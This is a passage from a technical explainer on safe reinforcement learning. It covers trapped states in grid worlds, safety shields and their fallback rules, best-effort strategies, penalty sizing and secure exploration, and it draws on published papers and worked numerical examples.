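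With that information, one capture blocks the step from $d = 3$, $k = 5$ into cell 4. But the record doesn't generalise, so the equivalent step from $d = 4$, $k = 6$ into cell 5 is still allowed. Across the 64 combinations in the earlier table, 20 moves take the agent from safety into a trap. The agent would have to be caught once for each of them before the record matched the shield that the backward algorithm computes in advance.

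The table could be extended to count a state as harmful when all its actions are blocked. The record would then spread backwards through the trap, much as it does in the backward algorithm. But the agent would have to try every action in every trapped state along the way, and fail each time.

### Not knowing which state it is in

An agent can be in a safe state and still have no safe action, if it doesn't know which state that is. In this example, the agent (A) is in the middle of a dark passage with a shelter at each end:

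```
[S][ ][ ][A][ ][ ][S]
```

The rules are the same as in the corridor. A pursuer is in a cell next to the agent, but the agent can't tell on which side. The table shows the worst possible outcome of each move.

| Agent's move | Pursuer on the left | Pursuer on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | caught | reaches the shelter |
| Stand still | caught | caught |
| Right | reaches the shelter | caught |

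If the agent knew where the pursuer was, it could walk to the opposite shelter and stay one cell ahead all the way, so neither state is a trap on its own. But no move is safe in both columns, so the set of the two states is a trap.

When the agent can't observe the full state, a shield has to work with the set of states the agent could be in. It allows an action only if every observation that could follow leaves a set from which the agent can still stay safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach on six grid problems.

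An agent can sometimes avoid a trap by gathering information. Suppose the pursuer is two cells away instead of one, again on an unknown side, and the agent can use a turn to scan the passage. Walking left or right is unsafe because the agent might end up next to the pursuer, which then catches it. Scanning is safe whichever side the pursuer is on, because although the pursuer comes one cell closer, the agent then knows which way to run. If the agent stands still without scanning, it may end up in the trap above.

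One of the six problems, Evade, has such an action. The agent has to reach an exit on a six-by-six grid while a faster robot chases it. It can see only two cells away, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one run that Carr and colleagues show, the shield blocked the moves south and east, and the agent scanned.

The shield doesn't account for how likely each state in the set is. In the dark passage, the agent would be trapped in the worst-case sense even if the pursuer were on the left with probability 0.99, but under a risk limit of 0.05 the agent could go right. The shield's advantage, as in the earlier safety games, is that the designer doesn't need to know the probabilities.

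The disadvantage is the number of possible sets of positions, which is about 69 billion for a single robot on a 36-cell grid. Carr and colleagues used a solver for logical constraints instead of listing them all, and computed each shield within a few minutes.

The agents trained for 5,000 episodes in each of six problems. Without a shield, one of the learning algorithms broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 episodes per problem. With a shield, it never did. Giving an unshielded agent a list of the possible states helped it learn but didn't keep it safe. The list describes where the agent might be now, while the shield also accounts for what could happen next.

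In some problems, the shield also made it much easier to find the goal. One is a maze of hidden traps, where the agent is unsure of its starting position and of how far each move takes it. An agent moving at random there crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. In Evade, the shield had little effect on what the agent learned, because the collisions it prevented rarely happened even without it.

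### Moves that are only safe together

Other learning agents create a different kind of uncertainty, because the result of one agent's move depends on what the others do in the same turn. Here robots A and B stand on two cells that are about to fill with lava:

```
[A][1]
[2][B]
```

Two robots can each reach cell 1 or cell 2 in one move, and they crash if they choose the same cell. Neither has a move that is safe whatever the other does, so by that standard both are trapped. But both can survive if they agree on which cell each will take.

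A central shield could choose for both robots, but it would need to communicate with each of them at every step. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis instead split a central shield into a separate list of allowed moves for each robot before the robots start. The robots can then choose independently, because every combination of moves from the lists is safe.

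For each situation, their algorithm starts with one joint move that the central shield allows, such as A to cell 1 and B to cell 2, which puts one move on each robot's list. It then tries to add other moves, one robot at a time, and keeps a new move only if it is safe in combination with everything already on the other robots' lists. Adding cell 2 to A's list would allow both robots to go there, so the algorithm rejects it. It rejects adding cell 1 to B's list for the same reason. This leaves each robot with only its original move.

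The lists can be longer when there is less danger. Suppose two robots face each other with one empty cell between them, and each can enter it or wait. If the algorithm starts with both waiting, it can let A enter, since B will be waiting. It then can't let B enter as well, because both might do so at once. If it had considered B first, it would have let B enter and refused A. Melcer and colleagues compare this to giving one robot the right of way.

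No robot can end up with an empty list, because the opening joint move already gives each one an action. But this requires the central shield to have at least one safe joint move in every situation the robots can reach. If lava were about to fill all four cells, the algorithm would have no safe joint move to start from. The robots must also be able to track the shield's state from what they observe, without knowing which moves the others chose, so the algorithm also rejects moves that would make this impossible.

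Melcer and colleagues tested the method on four grid maps where two robots had to swap places without colliding. Each robot had five actions, so there were 25 joint moves. The central shield allowed 23.3 of them on average and the separate lists allowed 22.1, so both blocked few moves. Both kinds of shield prevented every collision. On one map, unshielded robots still had about 12 collisions in 100 test episodes after training. Rewards were mostly similar with and without shields.

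The central shield still has to be computed, and its size tends to grow exponentially with the number of robots. Ten robots with five actions each have almost ten million joint moves. The shield also has to be based on a correct model. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their model with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had an accurate one.

They later tried to remove the need for a model. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each agent has a neural network that learns from experience to give every action a positive score. The shield divides each score by the highest one available and allows the actions whose result is above a threshold, usually 0.5. The highest-scoring action always gets 1, so every agent always has at least one allowed action.

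This guarantees the list isn't empty, but not that anything on it is safe. If an agent's three actions have scores of 0.02, 0.009 and 0.004, dividing by the highest gives 1, 0.45 and 0.2, and the shield allows the action that scored 0.02. The method assumes that every state has at least one safe joint move, which is true in many worlds without momentum. In a trapped state, the shield would still allow the action with the highest score, as if it were safe.

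## Choosing an action when none is safe

A shield's fallback rule sets what a trapped agent may do, and designers can write it in several ways. Papers that propose such rules usually describe them in only a sentence or a formula and don't test them against each other, so the comparison here relies on small examples.

### Four fallback rules

Let $m(s)$ be the lowest risk of any action in state $s$. On tile 1 of the slippery strip, the risks are 0.1 for moving west, 0.19 for standing still and 0.271 for moving east. With a risk limit of 0.05 the agent is trapped there, and the four rules allow the following:

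| Rule | Allowed in a trapped state $s$ | On tile 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Least risk | $\{a : \mathrm{risk}(s,a) = m(s)\}$ | west |
| Fixed action | $\{a_{\text{fix}}\}$ | whatever the designer fixed, such as standing still |
| Default policy | an action drawn from $\pi_{\text{default}}$ | depends on the policy |
| Raised limit | $\{a : \mathrm{risk}(s,a) \le \delta'\}$ with $\delta' \ge m(s)$ | west if $\delta' = 0.15$; west or standing still if $\delta' = 0.2$ |

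Pranger and Könighofer build the least-risk rule into their pre-shield, which switches to it automatically. The rule works well on tile 1, where it sends the agent straight back to firm ground. On tile 2, moving west and moving east have the same risk, 0.19, so the agent may choose either. The tie is harmless because both directions lead off the ice equally fast.

The rule depends on the computed risks being correct. But an agent may be in a trap because the shield's model was wrong, in which case the risks of the available actions are computed with the same faulty model.

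A designer can choose a fixed fallback action without any risk estimates. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests braking or landing, and Pranger and Könighofer let the designer of a post-shield supply a function that returns, for example, a braking action. However, the same action has to suit every trap. If the fixed action is standing still, an agent on tile 1 stays trapped there until it slides into the lava, which happens within 20 turns with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. The risk in the shield's table is much lower, at 0.19, because it is calculated for an agent that walks away after standing still once.

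If landing were safe from every state, it would belong in the model as an ordinary action, and the drone would never be trapped. A designer might still leave it out, because landing ends the mission and the drone shouldn't use it for convenience.

A default policy can do more than repeat one action. Shperberg and colleagues define the shielded policy in ShieldPPO, their method that records mistakes in a table, as

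$$\pi^{\mathcal S}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\mathcal S(s,a) & \text{if some action is allowed in } s,\\ \pi_{\text{default}}(a \mid s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal S(s,a)$ is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a blocked one, and $Z$ rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. The formula works with any default policy, so its usefulness depends entirely on which one the designer supplies. ShieldPPO has a further difficulty because its default policy takes over only when every action in the state is already in the table of catastrophic mistakes, so any action it picks repeats one of them.

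The survey suggests raising the limit but doesn't specify by how much. One method is to set several limits in advance, say 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5, and use the lowest one that at least one action meets. This gives the agent more freedom than the least-risk rule. If two actions have risks of 0.051 and 0.052, a limit of 0.15 allows both, while the least-risk rule blocks the second even if it is far better for the task.

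The trouble starts further up the ladder. On tile 2 the lowest risk is 0.19, so the limit rises to 0.5 and the agent may do anything, including stand still for as long as it likes. The shield also has to restore the old limit once the agent is out. With the limit still at 0.15, an agent on firm ground could walk back onto tile 1. (The relative risk test described earlier has a similar weakness.)

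### When one harm is much worse than another

The least-risk rule treats every harm as equally bad. Suppose a robot stands on a windy tile with two ways off. Going north ends in lava with probability 0.4, which destroys the robot and carries a penalty of 100. Going south ends in mud with probability 0.6, which has to be cleaned off and carries a penalty of 5. The designer marked both lava and mud as unsafe. Under this rule, the robot goes north because 0.4 is less than 0.6, although the expected penalty is $0.4 \times 100 = 40$ to the north and $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ to the south.

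The recursion that computes risk can compute expected cost instead:

$$\mathrm{loss}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, L(s').$$

If $s'$ is unsafe, $L(s')$ is the loss assigned to that harm. Otherwise, it is the lowest loss available from $s'$, or 0 if no steps are left to count. The fallback then allows the actions with the lowest loss.

This method helps even if the designer doesn't know exactly how bad each harm is. In the example, the robot should go south if the designer thinks lava is more than 1.5 times as bad as mud, and north only if the designer thinks the two harms are nearly equal.

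The designer's list of harms also helped create this trap. If mud weren't on the list, going south would carry no risk and the robot wouldn't be trapped. But the shield would then let it drive through mud on any ordinary trip. Tracking a separate risk for each harm avoids this dilemma but requires one calculation per harm.

### When every action looks equally bad

Suppose the agent is in cell 4 of the corridor and the pursuer is four steps from the junction ($d = 4$, $k = 4$). If the shield models the pursuer as an adversary, all three moves tie with a worst-case risk of 1, so the least-risk rule returns all of them. The agent then has the same choices it would have without a shield, even though the fallback is active.

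These moves can still lead to very different results against a real pursuer. Suppose that before each of its moves, the pursuer gives up and leaves for good with probability 0.1. If it needs $n$ moves to capture the agent, the agent survives with probability $1 - 0.9^n$.

| Agent's plan from $d = 4$, $k = 4$ | Pursuer's moves up to capture | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Walk out onto the junction | 4 | 34% |
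| Stand still in cell 4 | 8 | 57% |
| Retreat to cell 8 | 12 | 72% |

An action that lets the pursuer make the capture on its very next move leaves a chance of only 10%.

A designer who knew the probability of 0.1 could put it in the model, and the tie would disappear. Without that number, the backward algorithm's round numbers can break the tie. If $T(s')$ is the round in which the algorithm found state $s'$, with 0 for unsafe states, the time that an action guarantees is

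$$\mathrm{delay}(s,a) = 1 + \min_{s' \in \mathrm{Post}(s,a)} T(s').$$

At $d = 1$, $k = 1$, stepping onto the junction guarantees one turn, while either of the other two moves guarantees nine. Against the pursuer that may give up, stepping onto the junction gives a 10% chance of survival, and either of the other moves gives 61%.

At $d = 4$, $k = 4$, however, the formula gives 12 for all three moves, including the step towards the exit, because the agent can still turn around later and reach cell 8 long before the pursuer does. The agent can therefore walk towards the exit for three turns, which takes it to cell 1. If the pursuer pauses on even one of those turns, the agent has a lead of 1 and gets out. If not, the agent turns back, and the pursuer still catches it on turn 12.

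If the pursuer pauses on each turn with probability 0.1, the agent has a 27% chance of gaining that lead over the three turns. A single pause would not help an agent that went straight to cell 8.

Delay helps only if the agent's chances improve with time, for example because the pursuer may lose interest or somebody may come to help. On the slippery strip the agent's chances get worse with time, so it should choose the action with the lowest risk and use delay only to break ties.

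### Best-effort strategies

The walk to cell 1 is an attempt to act as well as possible from a losing position. Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, studies what playing well should mean in games where the opponent can force a loss. He argues against giving up because the opponent may behave randomly or even helpfully, and because the game may give the opponent moves that it doesn't have in reality. Both reasons apply to shields, whose models often overstate what the environment can do, to err on the side of safety.

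Faella compares whole strategies instead of single moves. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every possible opponent and better against at least one. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. He proves that the admissible strategies are exactly those with two properties:

- whenever the game so far allows the player to guarantee a win, the strategy does so;
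- whenever a win is still possible with the opponent's help, the strategy keeps it possible.

For an agent that only has to avoid harm, the second property turns into a simple test. Let $C$ be the set of states from which the agent could avoid harm forever if the environment cooperated. In a trapped state that belongs to $C$, the fallback allows

$$\{a : \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \cap C \neq \emptyset\},$$

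that is, every action with at least one hopeful outcome. A program can find $C$ with the usual backward algorithm by letting the agent choose the environment's moves as well as its own.

Suppose the agent is in cell 8 and the pursuer is in cell 7. Walking into the pursuer fails whatever the pursuer does, while standing still works if the pursuer turns away. Both actions have a worst-case risk of 1, but only standing still is admissible. In cell 4A of the survey's drone grid, where flying east means a certain crash, the admissibility test selects north, provided that the drone can get clear from there with the wind's help. You can apply this test without estimating how often gusts occur.

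But the test still allows many choices. At $d = 4$, $k = 4$, all three moves pass, because the pursuer might turn away after any of them. Dominance doesn't rank them either, because one imaginable pursuer leaves if the agent stands still and attacks if it runs, while another does the opposite, so neither plan is better against every pursuer. Even the step onto the junction at $d = 1$, $k = 1$ is admissible, since the pursuer might pause then.

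Choosing between such moves requires an assumption about how the opponent behaves. Faella considers maximising the chance of winning against an opponent that moves at random, but rejects using this rule alone. In one of his games, both strategies reach the goal with probability 1 against a random opponent, but only one reaches it against every opponent. For some applications, he suggests that the player should guarantee a win when it can and otherwise maximise its chance against a random opponent. A shield following this rule would apply the worst-case test inside the winning region and use computed risks outside it.

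Later papers call admissible strategies "best-effort". *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) describes an agent that will "do nothing that would needlessly prevent it from achieving its goal". LTLf is a logic for stating goals about finite runs. In a grid with walls, some moves aren't available in some cells. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) adapts the definition to such restrictions by comparing only strategies that obey them.

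*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) summarises Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin's results on how best-effort strategies relate to stronger ones. Every winning strategy is best-effort, and if a winning strategy exists, every best-effort strategy wins. A best-effort strategy also exists in every game, so an agent can follow one in trapped states without giving up a guaranteed win in ordinary states.

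*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) adds that if the environment cooperates enough for the agent to be able to guarantee the goal, a best-effort strategy will guarantee it. In the corridor, the agent would head for the exit as soon as a pause by the pursuer gave it a lead.

For complicated goals, the time needed to compute these strategies is doubly exponential in the size of the goal in the worst case. For simple goals, such as never entering an unsafe state, Faella's method takes about as much computation as solving the ordinary game.

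Holding out in cell 8 follows the approach that *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) calls robust synthesis. This approach aims to satisfy the requirements as well as possible in the worst-case environment, while a best-effort strategy improves the chances of satisfying all of them in a friendly one. Walking to cell 1 and then turning back looks attractive because it does both for a while. Most traps probably won't allow that, so the designer will have to decide which kind of environment to prepare for.

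Best effort can't help an agent choose an action when harm is certain. A car that can't stop in time fails in every environment, so no strategy dominates any other and all are admissible. The agent therefore has to choose between strategies by comparing the harms they cause.

### Ranking the rules

Minimum-violation planning starts from that question. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) looks for a path that satisfies the most important parts of a specification when no path satisfies all of it. In the version in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), each rule carries a penalty, and the planner minimises the penalties for the rules it breaks. In a simple form, with $w_i$ as the penalty for breaking rule $i$ once and $n_i$ as the number of times that plan $\pi$ breaks it, the planner solves

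$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i w_i\, n_i(\pi).$$

Imagine a warehouse robot in a cell that is about to flood. Staying ruins its motor (penalty 50), going north knocks over a shelf (penalty 10), and going east takes it out of its marked lane (penalty 1 per cell). Each option is certain to break a rule, so each has a risk of 1 and the least-risk rule ranks them equally. The planner therefore compares penalties and sends the robot east.

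Penalties add up, so the robot's choice depends on the route. If the route east crossed 12 unmarked cells, its total penalty would be 12, and the robot would go north into the shelf. A designer who wants to rule this out can instead rank one damaged shelf as worse than any number of lane violations.

Strict rankings are awkward when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one action has a 1% chance of hurting a person and another is certain to destroy the robot. A ranking that puts people first sacrifices the robot, which many designers would accept. But it also sacrifices the robot when the chance of injury is one in a billion, which hardly anyone would accept. With penalties, the designer has to decide how many robots an injury is worth, which is unpleasant but makes the trade-off explicit.

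Neither paper fully covers a grid world with pursuers and slippery tiles. The planner in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* assumes each action has one known result, and the 2013 paper leaves changing environments to future work. In such a grid world, a shield could use the same penalties in the expected-cost recursion above.

### Recovery within *k* steps

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields that guarantee recovery within $k$ steps. These shields were for hardware controllers, before anyone used shields for learning agents. The $k$ steps limit how long the shield may change the controller's output after the controller makes a mistake. The shield's output obeys the safety rules throughout, so "recovery" here does not mean getting out of danger, and the guarantee does not resolve a trap.

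A robot on a grid can have the same problem as the traffic light in the paper's main example. Suppose the robot must pause for one time step between moving north and moving south. While it is moving north, its faulty controller sends "north" and "south" together. The shield can replace this with "north" or "pause", but it has no information about which one the controller should have sent.

If the shield sends "north" and the controller's next command is "south", the shield has to change the output again to insert the missing pause. If it sends "pause" instead, it can pass on either command next turn. Pausing first changes the output for only one turn, so $k = 1$ is enough. Bloem and colleagues' program starts with $k = 1$ and tries larger values only if no such shield exists. For the traffic light, it found a shield with $k = 1$ in a fraction of a second.

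With larger values of $k$, the controller may make a second mistake before the recovery is over. The shield then enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the safety rules but no longer keeps its outputs close to the controller's. Bloem and colleagues justify this by assuming that mistakes are rare. That assumption is reasonable for a nearly finished chip but not for an untrained agent, which may choose badly on every turn. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant that restarts the recovery period after each new mistake.

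In the corridor, if the agent chooses to stand still at $d = 4$, $k = 5$ (where $k$ is again the pursuer's distance), such a shield replaces that choice with the move towards the exit in the same turn, because one step later would be too late. Bloem and colleagues make this point with a small example in which the shield controls the output but not the input, and the input alone can force a violation when the system is outside the winning region.

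Their method therefore lets an agent handle mistakes without entering a trap. Once an agent is trapped, a designer can at most measure how soon it gets out, which depends on the environment as well as the shield.

### Who should choose

When the options differ only in which harm they risk, someone has to judge which risk to take. A human operator could do this on the spot if there is time. The round counts give the worst-case time available, which is 12 turns at $d = 4$, $k = 4$. In the drone's cell 4A there may be only one turn, and the gust will hit before any operator responds.

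The designer can instead rank the harms in advance. Other people can review the ranking before the agent needs it, and the agent will apply it the same way every time. But the ranking will leave out any harm that nobody thought of.

Leaving the choice to the learner is the easiest option to build. A least-risk list with ties already does this, and Pranger and Könighofer mention that a post-shield could pick the replacement action with the highest Q-value, the learner's estimate of future reward. This makes sense among equally safe actions but less sense between lava and mud, unless the designer has included penalties for both in the reward, in which case the designer has already ranked them.

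A sensible arrangement would use all three. The ranking removes the options that are clearly worse, the learner chooses among the rest, and the shield calls the operator whenever enough turns remain for a reply. While it waits, it can choose actions that delay harm.

### What a shield should record and explain

The shield should save a record when the agent enters a trap, not only when harm occurs. In the corridor, the capture can come 12 turns after the mistake, so a log of only the last ten turns would miss the mistake and show the agent retreating sensibly from a pursuer. The record should include the last state in which an action still passed the test, the action the agent took there and the risks the shield had computed.

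That record often shows the cause. If the agent was already trapped on the first turn, the starting state was wrong. If it entered a state that the model didn't predict, either the model or the shield's observation of the state was wrong. Under a risk limit, the agent may also have landed in a state that the model predicted was possible but unlikely. This can be bad luck, but repeated cases suggest that the model's probabilities are wrong.

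Operators also need to understand what the shield is doing. A shield is usually a large table of states and actions, which is hard to understand by itself. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) turns the table into three kinds of small tree and tests them on Frozen Lake and other environments. In Frozen Lake, each move had a 5% chance of slipping in another direction, and the risk limit was 0.075.

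One tree shows the operator what kind of state the agent is in, using questions such as how far away the nearest hole is. A second shows which actions the shield allows, and summarizes the least-risk rule in a form a person can check. For the trapped states in the example, its rule is to move east if the distance to the next hole in that direction permits, and otherwise to move to the nearest safe state. A third tree shows how a blocked action could end in harm. For a move north from one cell, it lists routes into a hole with a total probability of 0.08, just above the limit.

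The trees are far smaller than the tables. For a three-lane motorway where the car can change speed, the table had 232,216 entries, while the tree that sorts states had 57 nodes and the trees for actions averaged about 45. Rieder and colleagues measured only size and left testing whether people understand the trees to a future study.

The third tree is less useful in a trap than elsewhere. The program adds the most likely routes to harm until their total probability passes the limit, then stops. That explains why the shield blocked an action, but in a trapped state every action is over the limit, and an operator wants to know by how much. An action with a risk of 0.08 and one with a risk of 0.9 could both produce trees that end just above the limit of 0.075. The shield should show each action's full risk next to its tree.

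### Does a fallback hide a lost guarantee?

A critic could say that fallback rules make a shield look more reliable than it is. The settings file sets the risk limit at 0.05, but on tile 1 the agent faces a risk of at least 0.1. Pranger and Könighofer's software gives the learning algorithm a list of allowed actions whether the normal rule or the fallback rule produced it, and the list doesn't show which one did. Someone who only counts accidents won't notice the problem until the agent slides.

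The temptation grows as the limit gets stricter. A designer can set the limit to zero and still get a shield that never runs out of actions, because the fallback supplies them wherever the limit can't be met. Brorholt and colleagues' cautious shields mostly relied on the fallback in this way before their first update.

The objection is right about the danger, but removing the fallback wouldn't restore the guarantee. The agent would still be on tile 1, and its next move would depend on how the program handles an empty list. The least-risk rule supports a weaker claim. If the model is right and the agent keeps taking the safest action, its chance of harm is $m(s)$, the lowest of any policy. Designers should state this claim separately instead of presenting the old limit as if it covered both cases.

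Researchers should report how often the shield's fallback is active, since even a low rate can matter. Suppose it is active for 1% of a 1,000-step mission, and each of those ten steps carries an independent 10% chance of harm. Those steps alone give the mission about a 65% chance of harm, even though the shield enforced its limit on the other 990.

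## What a learning agent makes of trapped states

Many learning agents have no shield and learn about danger only from a penalty. Trapped states make this difficult because the penalty can come long after the mistake that caused it.

### A penalty that arrives late

In the corridor, an agent that steps from $d = 3$, $k = 5$ into cell 4 is captured 12 turns later. Suppose it collects an object worth 0.5 as it enters cell 4 and receives a penalty of $P$ when it is captured. Stepping in is then worth $0.5 - \gamma^{12} P$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and walking out to the shelter is worth 0.

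With $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty is discounted to 28% of its size, since $0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$. The agent therefore does better by entering the trap unless $P$ exceeds about 1.8. With $\gamma = 0.8$, $P$ has to exceed about 7.3. Below these thresholds, entering the trap maximises the agent's discounted return, so an agent that prefers the trap hasn't learned badly.

The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay. In a 40-cell corridor, the capture can come 80 turns after the mistake, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the penalty must exceed about 2,300 to outweigh the same object.

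Even a large enough penalty takes time to affect the decision that matters. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward for each action in each state and updates it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the update and $s'$ is the next state. If all the estimates start at zero, the first capture lowers only the estimate for the agent's last action. The other actions in that state still have estimates of zero, so the maximum is zero and the state looks harmless from one step earlier. As with the record of catastrophic mistakes described earlier, the agent has to fail with every action in a trapped state before the state looks bad.

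### How large the penalty has to be

Thomas and colleagues derive a penalty that is large enough for every trap in an environment. In their version of the problem, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and receives $-C$ at every step. All other rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and harm follows within $H^*$ steps of entering a trap.

At best, an agent that makes a fatal choice collects $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the penalties begin. Its return is then

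$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that makes a safe choice can stay safe forever, so its return is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, even if every step pays the minimum. The safe choice is always better if the first amount is smaller than the second, which gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

A designer who imposes the penalty only once has to use $C/(1-\gamma)$ instead, which is the discounted sum of the endless series of penalties, counted from the first penalty. The table applies this to the corridor, with rewards between 0 and 0.5 and a capture 12 turns after the mistake.

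| Discount factor | Weight of the capture | Penalty needed if the object pays 0.5 once | Penalty needed by the general bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7% | 7.3 | 33.9 |
| 0.9 | 28% | 1.8 | 12.7 |
| 0.99 | 89% | 0.56 | 6.4 |

The general bound is higher because it allows for an agent that collects 0.5 on each of the 12 turns. To cover every trap in the corridor, the designer would need $H^* = 16$, which raises the penalty at $\gamma = 0.9$ to about 22.

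The designer needs to know which states are unsafe, but not which ones are trapped. The result assumes that every action has one fixed outcome and that harm comes within a known number of steps. A pursuer that may wait at the junction for any length of time violates the second assumption. The result also assumes the agent has already found the best policy, so it doesn't guarantee safety during training.

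Random outcomes cause a more serious problem. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension that counts an action as safe if its lowest achievable risk is below $p$. They assume that any other action leads to harm within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. If rewards are never negative, their condition on the penalty can hold only when $q\gamma^H > p$. But they note that $q$ can't exceed $p$, and $\gamma^H$ is less than 1, so no penalty is large enough to meet the condition.

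A penalty doesn't enforce a risk limit, because a higher reward can outweigh it. If $p = 0.1$, an action with a risk of 0.099 counts as safe and one with a risk of 0.1 doesn't. A penalty of 100 makes the second action worse by at most 0.1, so a slightly higher reward can still make it the better choice. With a penalty of 10,000, the same thing can happen when the two risks are closer together.

In Thomas and colleagues' experiments, the program learned a model of the environment and recomputed the penalty $C$ from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. On four simulated robot tasks, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and predictions ten steps ahead, it earned rewards similar to or better than those of several model-free safe learning methods, with far fewer violations. Larger values of $C$ reduced violations further but slowed learning. *ROSARL* (2023) also estimates the penalty during training,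 using the range of rewards and value estimates so far, and tests this with Q-learning on a grid with lava.

### When failing early pays

Ending the episode when harm occurs can make the harm attractive to the agent. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, assume that every unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode. They argue that such an action can't be part of an optimal policy.

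This isn't true if ordinary steps are penalized. Suppose each step has a penalty of 1, and falling into lava has a penalty of 2 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking to an exit ten steps away brings a total discounted penalty of about 6.5, so the agent does better by falling in. The endless penalty in Thomas and colleagues' version prevents this, as long as $C$ is greater than 1 in this example.

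Step penalties also affect what the agent learns to do inside a trap. From $d = 4$, $k = 4$, it can walk out and meet the pursuer on turn 4, or retreat to cell 8 and be caught on turn 12. Suppose the penalty for capture is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and there is no step penalty. The discounted penalty is 0.73 for walking out and 0.31 for retreating, so the agent learns to delay, which is often sensible. If each turn before the capture adds a penalty of 0.2, the totals are 1.27 and 1.69, and the agent learns to walk into the pursuer.

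### Secure exploration

An agent can also learn about danger separately from the task. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) study environments with many dead ends and distant rewards. They call this combination the bridge effect, after a narrow bridge where almost any wrong step is fatal. A dead end here is a trap where harm is certain.

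A condition called security limits how often an exploring agent may try each action. If an action leads to a dead end with probability 0.8, the agent may take it at most 20% of the time. In general, if an action leads to a dead end with probability at least $1-\lambda$, the agent may take it with probability at most $\lambda$.

The agent doesn't know these probabilities, so it learns a second value, $q_e(s,a)$, alongside the value for its task. This second value counts $-1$ for ending in failure and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. A capture 12 turns away therefore counts as much as one on the next turn. Once the agent has learned the value correctly, $-q_e$ is the action's risk as defined earlier, over an unlimited number of steps. The exploration policy $\eta$ then has to satisfy

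$$\eta(a \mid s) \le 1 + q_e(s,a).$$

If an action leads to a dead end with probability 0.8, those outcomes contribute $-0.8$ to its value. The other outcomes can't contribute anything positive, so the value is at most $-0.8$ and the cap is at most 0.2.

Removing the discount works here because the agent receives the $-1$ only once. If every step is penalized until the agent reaches a goal, the undiscounted penalty for a dead end is infinite. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses replacing this infinite penalty with a finite one.

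In a dead end, every action has a value of $-1$, so every action's probability is capped at zero. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so the agent can't satisfy the condition. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* shows that the reverse also holds, that a state is a dead end if all its actions have a value of $-1$, so a designer with accurate values can use them to recognise dead ends.

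Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020), in *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application for the same method, give a formula for choosing actions:

$$\eta(a \mid s) = \frac{1+q_e(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \left(1+q_e(s,a')\right)}.$$

If every value is $-1$, the formula would divide zero by zero, so the agent instead chooses uniformly at random. If harm really is certain, this is as safe as any other way of choosing.

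The condition can also fail before the agent reaches a dead end. Suppose each of three actions leads to a dead end with probability 0.8. The caps of 0.2 each sum to 0.6, so no policy can satisfy them all. The formula still gives each action a probability of one third, which is above its cap. This can't happen if at least one action carries no risk, because that action's cap is 1.

The caps barely change the agent's behaviour when the risks are small. On tile 1 of the slippery strip, the formula gives probabilities of 0.37 for moving west, 0.33 for standing still and 0.30 for moving east. The method is best at discouraging actions that are almost certain to be fatal.

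### The bridge experiments

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri tested this on a grid whose top row is a bridge. The agent starts at one end and has to reach the other. Any step off the bridge leads to a fall of random length, during which the agent's actions have no effect. The agent gets no signal about the fall until it ends.

Q-learning with three standard exploration methods could need millions of episodes to learn to cross bridges of length 11 to 15. The secure random walk learned to cross a bridge of length 25 in fewer than 3,000 episodes. The paper estimates that conventional Q-learning might need tens of millions.

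This difference is plausible because a random explorer with an even chance of falling at each step would complete 25 steps about once in 34 million attempts. An agent that learns which steps are fatal can avoid them in later attempts.

The agent still has to fall to learn this, because all actions begin with equal probabilities and each cap drops only after bad experiences. So secure exploration reduces repeated mistakes but, unlike a shield built from a correct model, doesn't prevent the first ones.

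It also protects only exploration. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri prove that Q-learning can still find the best policy for the task while the explorer avoids dead ends, but under their formal definition a dead end never offers a positive reward. A trap containing an object worth 0.5 doesn't meet that definition. The explorer would soon avoid the object, since $q_e$ doesn't include its reward, but the final policy maximises the ordinary discounted return and might still enter the trap.

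### Later work on recognising dead ends

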